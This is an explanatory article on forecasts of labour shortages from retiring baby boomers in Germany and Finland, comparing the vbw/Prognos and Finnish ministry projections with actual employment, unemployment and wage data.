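# Labour shortages forecast for Europe's retirement waves: what happened to jobs, automation and youth unemployment

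## What a labour shortage is, and why retirements were expected to cause one

Since the late 1980s, governments and forecasters in Europe have warned that employers would run short of workers, at first because the number of young people was shrinking and later because the large generations born after the Second World War were about to retire. In June 2026 The News' *German working age population to shrink dramatically* reported a forecast by the German Economic Institute (IW), an employer-funded research institute in Cologne, that Germany's working-age population would fall by 4.3 million by 2036. Yet in the first quarter of 2026, unemployment was 15.1% among the euro area's labour force aged 15 to 24, against 6.3% for the labour force as a whole, according to the European Central Bank economists Chaloupka and Dias da Silva (2026) in *Youth employment amidst cooling labour demand*.

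Those who warned of shortages reasoned that large cohorts (people born in the same year or span of years) would reach pension age and leave work. Smaller cohorts would follow them, so the labour force (everyone who has a job or is looking for one) would shrink. Employers would still want to fill the retirees' posts, but some of those posts would stay empty. Employers would then compete for the few young people available, and youth unemployment would fall.

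*Population development in independent Finland*, a December 2007 article from Statistics Finland, reported that more people were leaving working age than entering it. It predicted that the supply of labour would fall, causing a shortage unless workers came from abroad. It did not predict that young Finns would find work easily, though people often hope for this when a shortage is forecast.

Predictions about retirement waves can involve three separate claims: that the workforce will shrink, that employers will be unable to hire, and that young people will find work easily. A country can lack nurses and electricians while graduates in other fields are still looking for work. Expecting each retirement to open a job for a young person requires something close to the lump-of-labour assumption, which holds that the number of jobs is fixed. The forecast also had dissenters. FEPS's *Unemployment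 is a greater threat than demographics* (2016), a policy brief from a centre-left think tank in Brussels, accepted that the demographic pressure was real but argued that youth unemployment was the more significant issue in many countries.

### When the large cohorts reach pension age

A retirement wave is a period when an unusually large generation retires, so that more people leave work than enter it. Its timing depends on births about sixty years earlier, which peaked at very different times in Finland and Germany.

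Finland's short, steep baby boom began right after the Lapland War of 1944–45, according to *Population ageing mismatches lives and Finnish society* (2020), published by the Finnish trade union confederation STTK. Statistics Finland's figures show that births reached a record 108,168 in 1947, fell below 57,000 in 1973 and then stayed roughly level for three decades. When the people born in the boom reached working age in the 1960s, Finland did not have enough jobs for them, and hundreds of thousands of Finns left for Sweden in that decade and the next, though some came back. Forecasters expected the same generation's retirement to cause a shortage of workers.

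Germany's baby boom came after the small birth cohorts of 1945 to 1949. *Geburtenentwicklung in der Zeit des Babybooms* (2010), a report by the German Centre of Gerontology (DZA), counts more than 1.2 million births in every year from 1959 to 1968. Births peaked at 1.36 million in 1964, according to *Geborene und Gestorbene*, a data page from Germany's federal agency for civic education (bpb). In *Die Babyboomer erreichen das Rentenalter*, Deschermeier and Schäfer (2026) define the boomers more broadly, as people born from 1954 to 1969, because West Germany alone had at least 1.1 million births in each of those years.

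| | Finland | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Years of high births | 1946–49 | 1954–69 |
| This generation turns 60 | 2006–09 | 2014–29 |
| This generation turns 65 | 2011–14 | 2019–34 |
| Largest cohort | 1947 | 1964 |
| Largest cohort turns 60 | 2007 | 2024 |
| Largest cohort turns 65 | 2012 | 2029 |

Finland's retirement wave has therefore passed, so its forecasts can be checked in full. Germany's is still under way. In *Die Babyboomer*, Pötzsch and zur Nieden expect the number of people reaching pension age to peak in the late 2020s. Deschermeier and Schäfer estimate that five million of the more than 19 million German boomers, roughly a quarter, had reached the statutory pension age by June 2026.

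Germans born in 1964 turn 67 in 2031, the same year that those born in 2011 turn 20. Germany had 1.36 million births in 1964 and 663,000 in 2011, so on births alone about 49 people will reach 20 for every 100 who reach 67. Deaths and migration alter both figures. iwd's *Die Zahl der Erwerbspersonen sinkt* (2026), from IW's news service, puts German births in 2025 at about 650,000, so the group turning 20 in 2045 will also be small.

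The expected wave of retirements is the firmest part of the argument, because everyone who will retire in the next twenty years is already alive. In *By 2035, one quarter of Germany's population will be aged 67 or over* (2025), Germany's Federal Statistical Office (Destatis) projected the population under 27 combinations of assumptions about births, life expectancy and migration. The population aged 20 to 66, which was 51.2 million in 2024, declines in all of them. Destatis does not call these figures forecasts, since they show what would happen under the stated assumptions. They also count everyone in the age group, whether or not they work.

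### From people of working age to workers

The working-age population usually means everyone aged 15 to 64, though some sources, including Destatis, use another range. The participation rate is the share of a group that is in the labour force. According to Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, ageing reduces the supply of labour in two ways. Fewer people of working age remain, and those who do are older on average, which makes them less likely to have a job or look for one.

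Ageing can shrink a labour force even when the number of working-age people stays the same. Imagine a town with 1,000 working-age residents, of whom 500 are younger, with a participation rate of 90%, and 500 are older, with a rate of 70%. Its labour force is 800. If the town ages until 400 are younger and 600 are older, the labour force falls to 780, although the town still has 1,000 working-age residents. If participation among the older residents then rises from 70% to 75%, the labour force grows to 810, which is larger than at the start.

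So a population forecast can be right while the labour supply forecast built on it is wrong. Germany's Federal Institute for Population Research (BiB) made a similar point in *Babyboomerlücke auf dem Arbeitsmarkt* (2025). It expected the working-age population to fall steeply by 2035 and the worker shortage to worsen, but also described how labour supply could still stay high.

On the employers' side, the usual measure is the vacancy rate, the share of all posts that are unfilled. A hospital with 970 nurses and 30 open nursing posts has a vacancy rate of 3%. That figure alone does not establish a shortage, since people regularly change jobs and employers need a few weeks to replace them. McGuinness, Staffa and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a New European Indicator of Potential Skill Shortages*, estimate that only about 2% of vacancies in the European Union are likely to be affected by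 a skill shortage. Their estimate is 5.1% for information technology professionals and close to zero for the most elementary jobs. Posts can also stay empty for other reasons, such as bad hours or a remote location, so the share that is hard to fill may well be higher.

### Three ways to count young people without work

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, counts people as unemployed if they have no work, have looked for it in the past four weeks and could start within two weeks, so those who want a job but have stopped looking are not counted. The youth unemployment rate divides the unemployed aged 15 to 24 by the labour force of that age, which excludes most full-time students. Eurostat's *Euro area unemployment at 6.2%*, a news release on the December 2025 figures, therefore warns against reading the rate as the share of all young people who are jobless. Eurostat's *Youth unemployment*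 (2023) also gives the youth unemployment ratio, which divides the same unemployed people by everyone of their age. The NEET rate is the share of young people not in employment, education or training. The OECD's *Youth not in employment, education or training (NEET)* explains that this includes people who are not looking for work.

Take an invented population of 1,000 people aged 15 to 24:

- 340 have a job.
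- 60 are unemployed. Of these, 20 are students looking for part-time work and 40 are not in education.
- 600 neither work nor look for work. Of these, 550 are studying and 50 are not, perhaps because they are ill or looking after a child.

The labour force is 400. The NEET group is 90 people, the 40 unemployed who are not in education plus the 50 who neither study nor look for work. The last column of the table shows what happens if 100 of the 340 workers give up their jobs to study full time.

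| Measure | At the start | After 100 workers become students |
|---|---|---|
| Youth unemployment rate | 60 of 400 = 15% | 60 of 300 = 20% |
| Youth unemployment ratio | 60 of 1,000 = 6% | 60 of 1,000 = 6% |
| NEET rate | 90 of 1,000 = 9% | 90 of 1,000 = 9% |

The headline unemployment rate jumps by five points even though no more people are looking for work. When the rate is 15%, as in the euro area, the share of all young people who are unemployed could be 6% or much higher, depending on how many of them study.

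If every number in the example were halved, all three measures would stay the same, so a smaller cohort does not by itself lower the youth unemployment rate. The rate falls only if the number of jobs that young people hold shrinks by a smaller proportion than the number of young people who want a job.

### The wage test

Barnow, Trutko and Piatak (2013) note in *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* that the term "labour shortage" has no agreed definition. Under their own definition, now a common one, a shortage exists when employers in a particular place want, over a sustained period, more workers than are available and willing to work at the prevailing wage and conditions. The prevailing wage and conditions are an important part of this definition. A restaurant that offers €12 an hour on a street where the others pay €15 will struggle to find cooks, but that doesn't mean the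 city has too few of them.

Economists therefore look at pay. If workers in an occupation are scarce, employers should compete for them, and wages there should rise faster than elsewhere. Higher pay attracts applicants and leads some employers to drop posts that are no longer worth the cost. This should continue until supply meets demand and the shortage ends.

How long that takes was the subject of Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*. Kenneth Arrow, later a Nobel laureate, was studying American complaints about a lack of engineers and scientists. He assumed that pay rises in proportion to the shortage, and asked what happens if demand keeps growing in the meantime. Reduced from his many linked markets to a single occupation, the model is

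change in the shortage per year = *e* − *s* × *k* × shortage

where *e* is the number of posts by which the gap between demand and supply would widen each year at unchanged pay, *s* is the number of posts by which a 1% pay rise narrows it, and *k* is the yearly pay rise, in per cent, that each unfilled post brings about. The shortage grows until it reaches *e* / (*s* × *k*), and then stays there. Pay by then rises by *e* / *s* per cent a year.

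Suppose the gap widens by 400 posts a year, a 1% pay rise closes 200 of them, and employers raise pay by 1% a year for every 1,000 posts they cannot fill. The shortage settles at 2,000 posts, with pay rising 2% a year. If employers raise pay twice as much for the same shortage, it settles at 1,000 posts, and pay still rises 2% a year.

Arrow was describing growing demand, but a retirement wave that removes 400 workers a year widens the gap just as much. In the model, a shortage can last as long as the wave does, with pay rising throughout, and fades once the wave has passed. The model therefore doesn't explain unfilled jobs where pay is flat.

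Burstedde and Schüler (2021), in *Are Wages in Germany Responsive to Skilled Labor Shortages?*, compared occupations in Germany over time and found that pay does respond to a lack of skilled workers, more so in highly complex jobs than in simpler ones. The response is limited because collective agreements set many wages and customers will pay only so much. Börschlein, Bossler and Popp, in *Scarce Workers, High Wages?*, measured how German wages responded to tightness, the number of vacancies per jobseeker, between 2012 and 2022. They estimate that a doubling of tightness raises wages by 0.3% to 0.8%. Because tightness rose so much in that decade, this accounts for 7 to 19% of the increase in real wages.

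Wages do respond, then, but weakly, which makes the wage test harder to apply than the textbook version suggests. Slow-moving pay may mean that workers are not very scarce, or that *k* is small, in which case a shortage can become large and last for years. Rising pay is also ambiguous, since wages go up when productivity does.

### Output, productivity and the number of workers

All of this takes the employers' demand for workers as given. It depends on how much they produce and on how much each worker produces:

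workers needed = output / output per worker

A factory that makes 1,000 machines a year, at 10 per worker, needs 100 workers. If output and labour productivity, measured here as output per worker, both rise by 10%, the factory makes 1,100 machines at 11 per worker and still needs 100 workers. If only output rises, it needs 110. If ten of the original 100 workers retire and nobody replaces them, the remaining 90 can still make 1,000 machines if each makes about 11% more, whether through longer hours or better equipment. In *Growth weakness due to skills shortages*, written for the German state development bank KfW, Müller (2025) expects continued low birth rates to deepen Germany's skills shortage unless people of working age work more or productivity improves.

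The equation is true by definition, since output per worker is output divided by the number of workers, so it cannot show what causes what. If a country's workforce shrinks by 10% while its output stays level, productivity rises by 11%. Firms may have bought machines because they could not find staff. Or they may have bought the machines first, and then did not replace workers who retired because they no longer needed as many. The figures would be identical in both cases, but employers would have been short of workers only in the first.

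## How shortage forecasts are calculated, and how Germany's turned out

In March 2019, *Arbeitslandschaft 2025*, a study by the Bavarian employers' association vbw, projected that Germany would be short 2.9 million workers in 2025. The research firm Prognos calculated this figure by subtracting the number of workers it expected to be available from the number it expected employers to want. Now that 2025 is over, each part of the calculation can be compared with what happened.

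### Demand and supply

Prognos begins with an economic forecast, using a model of the world economy that covers 42 countries and divides Germany's economy into 62 industries. For each industry, Prognos projects output and output per worker, and uses these to calculate employment. In its 2019 study, it expected the German economy to grow by 1.6% a year from 2016 to 2025 while employment fell by 0.1% a year, so output per worker would have to rise by about 1.7% a year.

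Next they used the microcensus, Germany's large official household survey, to divide each industry's workers among occupations, and each occupation's workers among qualifications. They allowed for digital technology by continuing recent trends within industries and by analysing thousands of online job advertisements. They expected health and social care to have about 210,000 more workers by 2025, and trade about 130,000 fewer.

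These steps give the number of people who will be in work. Employers also have unfilled posts, so the forecasters added vacancies to get total demand, using a survey by the IAB, the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. There were 1.1 million vacancies in 2017, about 2.5% of all posts, and the forecasters assumed that the vacancy rate in each occupation would stay much the same. Total demand was just under 45 million workers in 2017 and changed little up to 2025.

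The supply forecast starts from an official population projection in which, from 2021 on, 200,000 more people a year move to Germany than leave it. It assumes that each group, defined by age, sex and field of training, keeps its existing participation rate and weekly hours. A woman of 60 in 2025 is therefore assumed to be as likely to be in the labour force as a woman of 60 with the same training was in 2017. Each new cohort is also assumed to end up with the mix of degrees and apprenticeships that 30- to 35-year-olds had in 2017. Under these assumptions, supply falls from 43.7 million workers in 2017 to 42 million in 2025 and about 38.5 million in 2045, mainly because the population ages.

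The gap is 1.1 million in 2017, which is the number of vacancies that year. It grows to 2.9 million in 2025 and peaks at 3.6 million in 2031, when many of the baby boomers have left the workforce.

The forecast shortage of 2.9 million is larger than the gap between total demand and total supply. On the study's rounded figures, demand in 2025 works out at about 44.4 million, which is 2.4 million more than supply. The other half a million comes from mismatch, because the forecasters added up the shortages in each field without subtracting the surpluses in others. If a country needs 100 more electricians and has 40 lawyers too many, this method gives a shortage of 100, although the country is only 60 people short overall.

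### Why a small change in behaviour can close a large gap

A hypothetical country has a million people of working age. Over eight years its output and its output per worker both grow by 12%, so employers want 770,000 workers at the end, as they did at the start. Meanwhile the number of younger people falls by 40,000.

| | Start | Eight years later, participation frozen | Eight years later, participation higher |
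|---|---|---|---|
| Younger people | 600,000 | 560,000 | 560,000 |
| Their participation rate | 85% | 85% | 87.5% |
| Older people | 400,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Their participation rate | 65% | 65% | 70% |
| Supply | 770,000 | 736,000 | 770,000 |
| Demand | 770,000 | 770,000 | 770,000 |
| Gap | 0 | 34,000 | 0 |

In the last column, labour supply is less than 5% larger than in the frozen case, but this closes the whole gap because the gap is a small difference between two large numbers. Germany had about 54 million people aged 15 to 64 in 2017, so each percentage-point rise in participation would have added roughly half a million workers. A rise of five or six points would have covered the 2.9 million shortfall.

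The result is just as sensitive to demand for workers. If the German economy had grown by 1.3% a year from 2017 to 2025 instead of 1.6%, with the same growth in productivity, employers would have wanted about a million fewer workers, which is over a third of the gap. Most economic forecasters would regard that difference in growth as minor.

### A hypothetical case and a flat warning

In their chapter on method, the forecasters describe the supply side as a hypothetical situation, not a forecast of the most likely development, and they add in a footnote that they expect participation rates to keep changing. Bertram Brossardt left these caveats out of the foreword he signed for the vbw, where he wrote that Germany would be short of up to 2.9 million workers in 2025. The summary a few pages later also omits the words "up to".

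The previous edition, vbw's *Arbeitslandschaft 2040* (2015), put this more plainly. It said that its most important contribution was to show how the German labour market could respond, and that suitable measures could stop the gap from opening at all.

The 2019 study estimates how many workers such measures could supply by 2025. Higher participation could add 950,000, longer hours for part-timers the equivalent of 1.3 million, better education 380,000 and retraining 195,000. Together that is 2.8 million, or nearly the whole gap. Some of the assumed changes are small. Part-timers' weekly hours, for instance, would rise by at most one hour every five years.

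To calculate demand, the forecasters used an ordinary forecast of employment, with roughly half a million fewer people in work in 2025 than in 2017. That put about 43.2 million people in work, 1.2 million more than the 42 million available on the supply side. The two figures cannot both come true, because there can't be more people in work than people available. Anyone who wanted the forecasters' best guess for 2025 should therefore have ignored the gap and looked at the employment forecast, which pointed to a fall of about 1% and something over a million unfilled posts.

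### Which workers would be missing

More than 80% of the projected gap in 2025 was a shortage of workers with vocational qualifications, which in Germany usually means an apprenticeship. Graduates made up 7% and people without qualifications 11%. Older workers with vocational training were retiring, and a growing share of young people were going to university. The forecasters expected 2.1 million fewer vocationally trained workers and 570,000 more graduates by 2025.

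| Field of training | Projected balance in 2025, as a share of demand |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing and production technology (vocational) | 18% short |
| Electronics and automation (vocational) | 13% short |
| Nursing (vocational) | 9% short |
| Engineering (degree) | 8% short |
| Medicine (degree) | 3% short |
| Law and economics (degree) | 7% surplus |
| Art (degree) | 7% surplus |

Much of this pattern arises because the forecast assumes that young people's training choices stay the same. If every new cohort contains as many law and economics graduates as the last, whatever their job prospects, a surplus builds up. The forecasters did not expect these graduates to be unemployed, because people with degrees can often take jobs that call for vocational training, while the reverse is rare. A law graduate might take an administrative job that used to go to someone with an apprenticeship. So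 although the forecast showed a shortage of 2.9 million workers, it did not imply that young people in general would find the work they had trained for.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Employment in Germany stayed close to its record high in 2025. About 46.0 million people living in the country were in work in November, according to Destatis' *Employment in November 2025 virtually unchanged from October* (2026). The average for the year was also about 46 million, 5,000 below the 2024 record, according to official figures reported in osna.fm's *Germany's Workforce Growth Stalls in 2025*.

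| | Forecast for 2025 | Outcome in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People available for work | 42.0 million | at least 46.0 million |
| People in work | about 43.2 million | 46.0 million |
| Workers that employers wanted | about 44.4 million | at least 46.0 million |

The supply forecast for 2025 was about four million too low even before counting the unemployed, because that many more people had jobs than were forecast to be available for work. The extra workers came from later retirement, more women working and immigration. The forecasters' most optimistic assumptions about participation would have added only 950,000 people. The demand forecast was also too low, since employers filled more jobs in 2025 than they had been forecast to need.

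Differences in how the two sources count workers may explain some of the gap, but they are unlikely to account for four million people. A more serious limitation is that the figures count people, not hours, so someone who works ten hours a week counts as much as someone who works forty. If many of the additional workers are part-time, the labour supply has grown by less than the headcount.

A shortage of 2.9 million workers would also have required more than twice as many vacancies as in 2018, when the IAB's preliminary count was just over 1.2 million. About 6.5% of all posts would have been vacant. Yet in November 2025, the year for which the shortage was forecast, about 2.9 million people were registered as unemployed. *Arbeitsmarkt im November 2026* (2026), from the Bundesagentur für Arbeit (Federal Employment Agency), gives 2,936,000 registered unemployed for that month, 51,000 more than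 a year earlier, which puts the November 2025 figure at 2,885,000.

The match is a coincidence, but it is hard to reconcile with a general lack of workers. It does not rule out shortages in particular occupations.

The labour market has weakened since. Daniel Terzenbach, a member of the agency's board, said in November 2026 that a slight economic recovery had failed to revive it. The unemployment rate was 6.2%, and employment was falling markedly, according to *Arbeitslosigkeit halbwegs stabil* (2026). Part of this fall may well be the predicted shrinkage arriving a little late, as people retire. But if retirements were the only cause, unemployment should be going down as employers turned to the people still looking for work. It has gone up over the year, which suggests that employers want fewer workers.

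### How the gap moved from edition to edition

The series began in 2008 with a forecast to 2030. A later edition, Prognos' *Arbeitslandschaft 2035* (2012), forecast a smaller gap, and Prognos revised the figure again in 2015 and 2019.

| Edition | Nearer gap | Later gap | Graduates' part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1.7 million in 2020 | 4.0 million in 2035 | 45% in 2035 |
| 2015 | 1.8 million in 2020 | 3.9 million in 2040 | about 28% in 2020 |
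| 2019 | 2.9 million in 2025 | 3.6 million in 2031, then falling | 7% in 2025 |

Successive editions forecast a later gap of fairly similar size but at different times. In the 2012 edition, the shortage reaches 4.0 million only in 2035. By 2019, the forecast peak had moved up to 2031 and was somewhat lower. The pandemic cut employment in 2020, so neither forecast for that year could be tested fairly.

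The last column changed most. The years differ, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but the direction is clear. In 2012 the forecasters expected a shortage of 1.8 million graduates by 2035. Seven years later they expected surpluses in several graduate fields, which they noted earlier studies had not shown. A school-leaver who chose a degree because of the 2012 edition would have been about 25 when the forecast changed.

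Much of the revision came from changes in the inputs. For the 2012 edition, the forecasters raised their net immigration assumption from 150,000 to 200,000 people a year, which added some 800,000 residents in the medium term. They also lowered their economic growth forecast and switched to newer survey data. In 2015, a better economic outlook raised the forecast gap for 2020 by 100,000. Between the 2015 and 2019 editions, they adopted a newer official population projection. The 2009 projection they had used before had Germany's population falling to 75.3 million by 2045, while the newer one put it at 80.2 million.

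The editions also start from different initial shortages. The 2008 study assumed that there was no shortage in its base year, 2004, while the 2015 and 2019 editions set the initial gap equal to the number of vacancies at the time. This is a sensible way to begin a projection, but if a gap predicted in one edition fails to open, the next edition starts from the current number of vacancies and its figures don't show the error.

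### Letting pay and occupations respond

The Prognos calculation projects labour supply and demand separately and assumes that nobody reacts to a shortage. Employers who cannot find electricians do not offer higher pay, and people who trained as electricians but work elsewhere do not come back. *Zukünftige Fachkräfteengpässe in Deutschland?* (Dräger, 2014) sorts German projections by whether they allow for such reactions. A 2013 projection by Kriechel and colleagues is at the opposite extreme from Prognos, because it assumes that wages adjust until no gap is left.

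Dräger sees some merit in leaving wages out, as she did in her own projection. The forecaster then does not have to guess how strongly people respond to pay, and the result can serve as an early warning in fields where wages change slowly, such as health care. A gap forecast this way shows where pressure on wages would build up, but not whether that pressure would be enough to close the gap.

Her study also shows that the amount of labour needed depends on the output target. She compared the labour Germany would need in 2030 to keep output per person on its trend with the labour needed to keep total output on its trend. If the population falls by 2%, maintaining output per person takes 2% less output and, at the same productivity, 2% fewer hours of work. She concluded that ageing could become an economic problem if participation, qualifications and immigration stopped rising while working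 hours kept falling.

The main German alternative to the Prognos series lies between Dräger's two extremes. The Federal Institute for Vocational Education and Training (BIBB) and the IAB have run it together since 2007. *Löhne und berufliche Flexibilitäten als Determinanten des interaktiven QuBe-Arbeitsmarktmodells* (Maier, Zika and colleagues, 2014) describes the first version in which supply and demand affect each other.

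The BIBB-IAB method differs from the Prognos method in three respects. First, the forecasters continue any trend they find in participation rates and hold a rate constant only if they find none. Second, they use tables that compare the occupations people trained for with the ones they work in, showing, for example, how many trained cooks work as cooks and which occupations the others went into. Third, pay in each occupation depends partly on how many workers are available for it. The forecasters used data for 2005 to 2011 to estimate how the share of people who stay in the occupation they trained for changes with pay. In the model, a shortage therefore raises wages, and higher wages keep or attract workers.

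Suppose employers want 1,000 electricians and only 900 people work as electricians. With everything frozen, the gap is 100. Now let pay rise:

- 40 trained electricians return from other jobs.
- 20 people move over from related trades.
- Employers drop 15 posts that are no longer worth the higher wage.

The gap among electricians is now 25. The effect on the national gap depends on where the 60 newcomers came from. If their old occupations had workers to spare, the national gap has shrunk by 75. If those occupations were also short of workers, their shortages have grown by 60, and the national gap has shrunk only by the 15 posts that employers gave up.

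Workers who change occupation can therefore remove a mismatch between fields, but they cannot replace people who have left the labour force. In the vbw forecast for 2025, the mismatch accounted for only about half a million of the shortfall of 2.9 million. The rest depends on whether labour force participation follows its trend or stays constant, and on how far higher pay reduces demand. The studies in the previous section found that German wages respond only weakly to scarcity, so this kind of model would not be expected to close every gap, and Maier and colleagues did not design theirs to do so. The project's 2014 report on its main results was titled, in translation, "Bottlenecks at the intermediate qualification level despite increased immigration".

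Continuing a trend is also risky. In *Leutemangel, Arbeitskräftemangel, Fachkräftemangel*, Helmrich and Zika, who both work on the BIBB-IAB projections, repeat a joke by the statistician Walter Krämer. He compared people who extrapolate trends to motorists driving at night without lights, who are fine until the first bend.

### Did the warning prevent the shortage?

Forecasters argue that having 46 million people in work does not discredit their projections. Helmrich and Zika describe long-range projections as if-then statements that show policymakers what will follow if certain conditions hold. They argue that projections can be useful and legitimate even when they miss, for example because politicians saw an imbalance coming and acted.

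They also warn that projections can lead to dangerous misunderstandings if their conditions are left out or ignored. The 2019 study handles these conditions well in its method chapter but badly in its foreword.

Germany's federal cabinet adopted two programmes in 2008 to improve education, make it easier to employ foreign workers and bring more women, older people and migrants into work. A law of 2012 gave people with foreign vocational qualifications the right to have them assessed, and in 2019 the government drafted a law to attract skilled workers from outside the EU. Brossardt had already written in the foreword to the 2012 edition that the smaller gap showed such measures were working.

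This defence can protect any forecast, because a shortage that never arrives can be credited to the warning. Telling a heeded warning from a wrong one takes evidence about why the extra workers appeared.

If participation was already rising before the warning and continued to rise at the same pace afterwards, the warning probably contributed little to the rise. Prognos attributes part of the improvement by 2012 to Agenda 2010, a package of labour market reforms that brought many people without qualifications into work. The government announced the package in 2003, five years before the first edition of the series, and intended it to reduce unemployment, so it is hard to count as a response to a predicted shortage.

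The reasons for immigration matter in the same way. When the forecasters raised their immigration assumption in 2012, they pointed mainly to weak labour markets in Greece, Spain, Portugal and Italy. In 2015, when net immigration to Germany exceeded 1.1 million, many of the arrivals were fleeing war. The Munich shortage forecast caused neither the weak labour markets nor the wars. Some immigrants did come through channels that governments had opened to recruit workers, and only their arrival could be credited to governments heeding the warning.

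A third kind of evidence is a comparison with people the policy did not affect. If a government raises the pension age for people born after a certain date, and employment jumps among them but not among people born just before it, the policy had an effect. One would still have to show that the government acted because it feared a labour shortage, rather than because of the cost of pensions. Countries can be compared in a similar way. If participation among older people rose as fast in countries where nobody was forecasting a shortage, the forecast did not cause the rise.

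Where employers responded to scarcity by raising pay or hiring people they had previously turned away, the forecast's fixed assumptions were wrong, because employers would have done this without any forecast.

From what is known so far, the defence explains only part of the forecast error. The measures in the 2019 study could have brought 950,000 more people into the labour force by 2025, but the actual number of workers exceeded the frozen supply by about four million. The forecasters had also written that immigration above their assumed level would be unnecessary if the other measures worked as well as possible.

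The defence is even weaker for the study's forecast that 43.2 million people would be in work, which was nearly three million too low. The projected gap was a hypothetical case that assumed behaviour would not change, so its failure to appear is little evidence about the forecasters' judgement. The employment figure was meant as a prediction and made no such assumption.

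## Earlier forecasts for Finland and other European countries, and what followed

Finland's retirement wave came about seventeen years before Germany's, so Finland is the best place to compare a shortage forecast with what happened over a whole wave of retirements.

The forecast of labour shortages was a sharp change from earlier worries about too few jobs. Finnish unemployment had risen from 3.2% in 1990 to 16.7% in 1994 and stayed above 10% until 1999, according to IZA World of Labor, a series of research summaries for policymakers. *Globalisation* (Ilmakunnas, Kiander and colleagues, 2000), a study for a government research institute, still had the subtitle "The end of work?"

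In December of that year the Ministry of Labour (Työministeriö) set up a project with officials from other ministries, the Finnish Centre for Pensions and the association of local authorities. They had to estimate how large the coming shortage would be, when it would arrive and which occupations and regions it would hit. They also had to make the public aware of it. Their final report was the ministry's *Varautuminen suurten ikäluokkien aiheuttamaan työmarkkinamuutokseen* (2003), roughly "Preparing for the labour market change caused by the large cohorts".

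### What the ministry expected

The officials expected about a million people, nearly half of everyone who had a job in 2000, to leave work through retirement or death between 2000 and 2015. At the time, about 55% of Finnish 60-year-olds had already retired, and only a little over a tenth of each cohort moved to an old-age pension at 65, the general pension age. The boom generation would therefore start to leave work well before 2011.

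To estimate how many people employers would need to hire, the officials added the number of leavers to the change in the number of jobs. This gave just under 680,000 openings for 2000 to 2010. Less than a tenth of these were new jobs, and the rest were replacement demand, meaning hiring to fill the posts of people who leave. Even declining occupations would need many recruits. For example, the officials expected employment in construction to fall, but they estimated its openings over fifteen years at 64% of its 2000 workforce, as high as in care work.

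| Per year | Late 2000s | Early 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Openings | almost 70,000 | 70,000 |
| New entrants | 55,000–60,000 | 55,000–60,000 |
| Shortfall | just over 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Shortfall if employment grew as the government wanted | just over 25,000 | just under 30,000 |
| Shortfall if nobody reacted to scarcity | over 20,000 | over 30,000 |

The last row is closest to the Prognos method for Germany, which holds behaviour constant. In their main forecast, the Finnish officials assumed that labour scarcity would keep older people in work longer and limit the number of jobs. These two assumptions cut the expected shortfall by about half.

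### The ministry's own doubts

The officials attached two large caveats to these figures. The first was that a shrinking workforce would cause no shortage if the economy did badly and the number of jobs fell. Työministeriö had already given a chapter to the business cycle in a 2001 interim report. The officials still thought it reasonable to expect shortages in the coming decades, because the change in the population was so large. They expected the working-age population, which had grown since 1945, to start falling in 2010 and to lose about 400,000 people by 2030.

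As a second caveat, the officials noted that Finland's unemployed jobseekers, who averaged 290,000 in 2001, were numerous enough on their own to cover the shortfall for several years. Their figures suggest a much longer period. A shortfall of 10,000 people a year for five years and 15,000 a year for another five adds up to 125,000, less than half of the unemployed. At 15,000 a year, it would take about 19 years to employ them all.

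A country can therefore have more people leaving work than entering it and still have high unemployment for a long time. The forecast compared these two yearly flows, but employers choose from everyone who wants a job, including people who have been looking for years.

The economist Pekka Parkkinen calculated that about half a million more Finns would have jobs if each age group returned to its highest employment rate since 1970. The officials considered this unrealistic for teenagers, many of whom now stayed at school. A return to the overall employment rate of 1989, a boom year, would have added 220,000 workers.

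The officials concluded that Finland had enough potential workers but would have difficulty matching them to jobs. Some of the older unemployed were waiting to qualify for a pension, and others had been out of work for years. A shortage arises when employers cannot fill posts quickly, however many people are registered as jobseekers. But the officials expected employers to become less demanding as workers grew scarce.

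The forecast has so many conditions that it is hard to prove wrong, but some of the officials' claims can be tested. For example, they expected employment to stay level in the late 2000s and then fall by a few thousand a year in the early 2010s.

### From the financial crisis to 2016

The first few years went much as the ministry hoped. Between 2000 and 2008, unemployment fell from 9.8% to 6.4%, and the share of working-age people with a job rose from 66.9% to 70.6%. Then the global financial crisis struck, just as the boom generation was passing 60.

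*Demographic change reduces labour force and number of employed*, published in the Bank of Finland Bulletin, separates the effect of ageing on employment from other changes between 2008 and 2015. It calculates how employment would have changed if each age group had kept its 2008 employment rate and only the groups' sizes had changed.

| Age | Change in employment from population alone | Actual change, 2008–2015 |
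|---|---|---|
| 15–24 | −6,000 | −32,000 |
| 25–34 | +25,000 | −19,000 |
| 35–54 | −49,000 | −94,000 |
| 55–64 | −11,000 | +15,000 |
| 65–74 | +11,000 | +35,000 |
| All | −30,000 | −94,000 |

Ageing explains about a third of the fall in employment. The economists attributed the rest to the business cycle, incentives to work and other factors. The labour force also shrank, as the ministry had predicted, but much more slowly than employment. It lost only 15,000 people because more older people kept working.

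People under 35 did worst, losing 51,000 jobs when population change alone would have given them another 19,000. People aged 55 and over gained 50,000. Recessions usually hit young people hardest because firms stop hiring, and Finnish governments had closed some routes into early retirement in these years, so the table cannot show whether older workers kept the young out.

Employment fell by about 13,000 a year from 2008 to 2015, while the ministry had expected it to fall by only a few thousand a year in the early 2010s. This left roughly 10,000 fewer posts to fill each year than forecast, enough to remove about two thirds of the predicted shortfall of 15,000. Older people who stayed in their jobs could easily have removed the rest.

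The financial crisis started the slump, but Finland's long stagnation had other causes. IZA World of Labor cites the collapse of the technology cluster around the phone maker Nokia, changes in the forest industry and, later, the sanctions between the EU and Russia. In 2016, output was still below its 2008 level and unemployment was 9.0%. Trading Economics' *Finland Job Vacancy Rate*, which repeats Eurostat figures, puts the lowest vacancy rate since 2002 at 0.7%, in the last quarter of 2013. That was five years after the crisis began, a year after the largest Finnish cohort turned 65, and almost exactly when the ministry had expected the most retirements.

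Pay gives little sign of a labour shortage either. *From Not Enough Jobs to Not Enough Workers*, by the Conference Board, an American business research group, predicted that retiring boomers would bring higher wages and lower profits to rich countries for fifteen years. In Finland, real earnings hardly changed between 2010 and 2015. This is weaker evidence than it would be in some other countries, because collective agreements cover over 90% of Finnish workers. Wages had kept rising in 2008 and 2009 while output fell sharply, and they might have been equally slow to respond to a shortage of workers.

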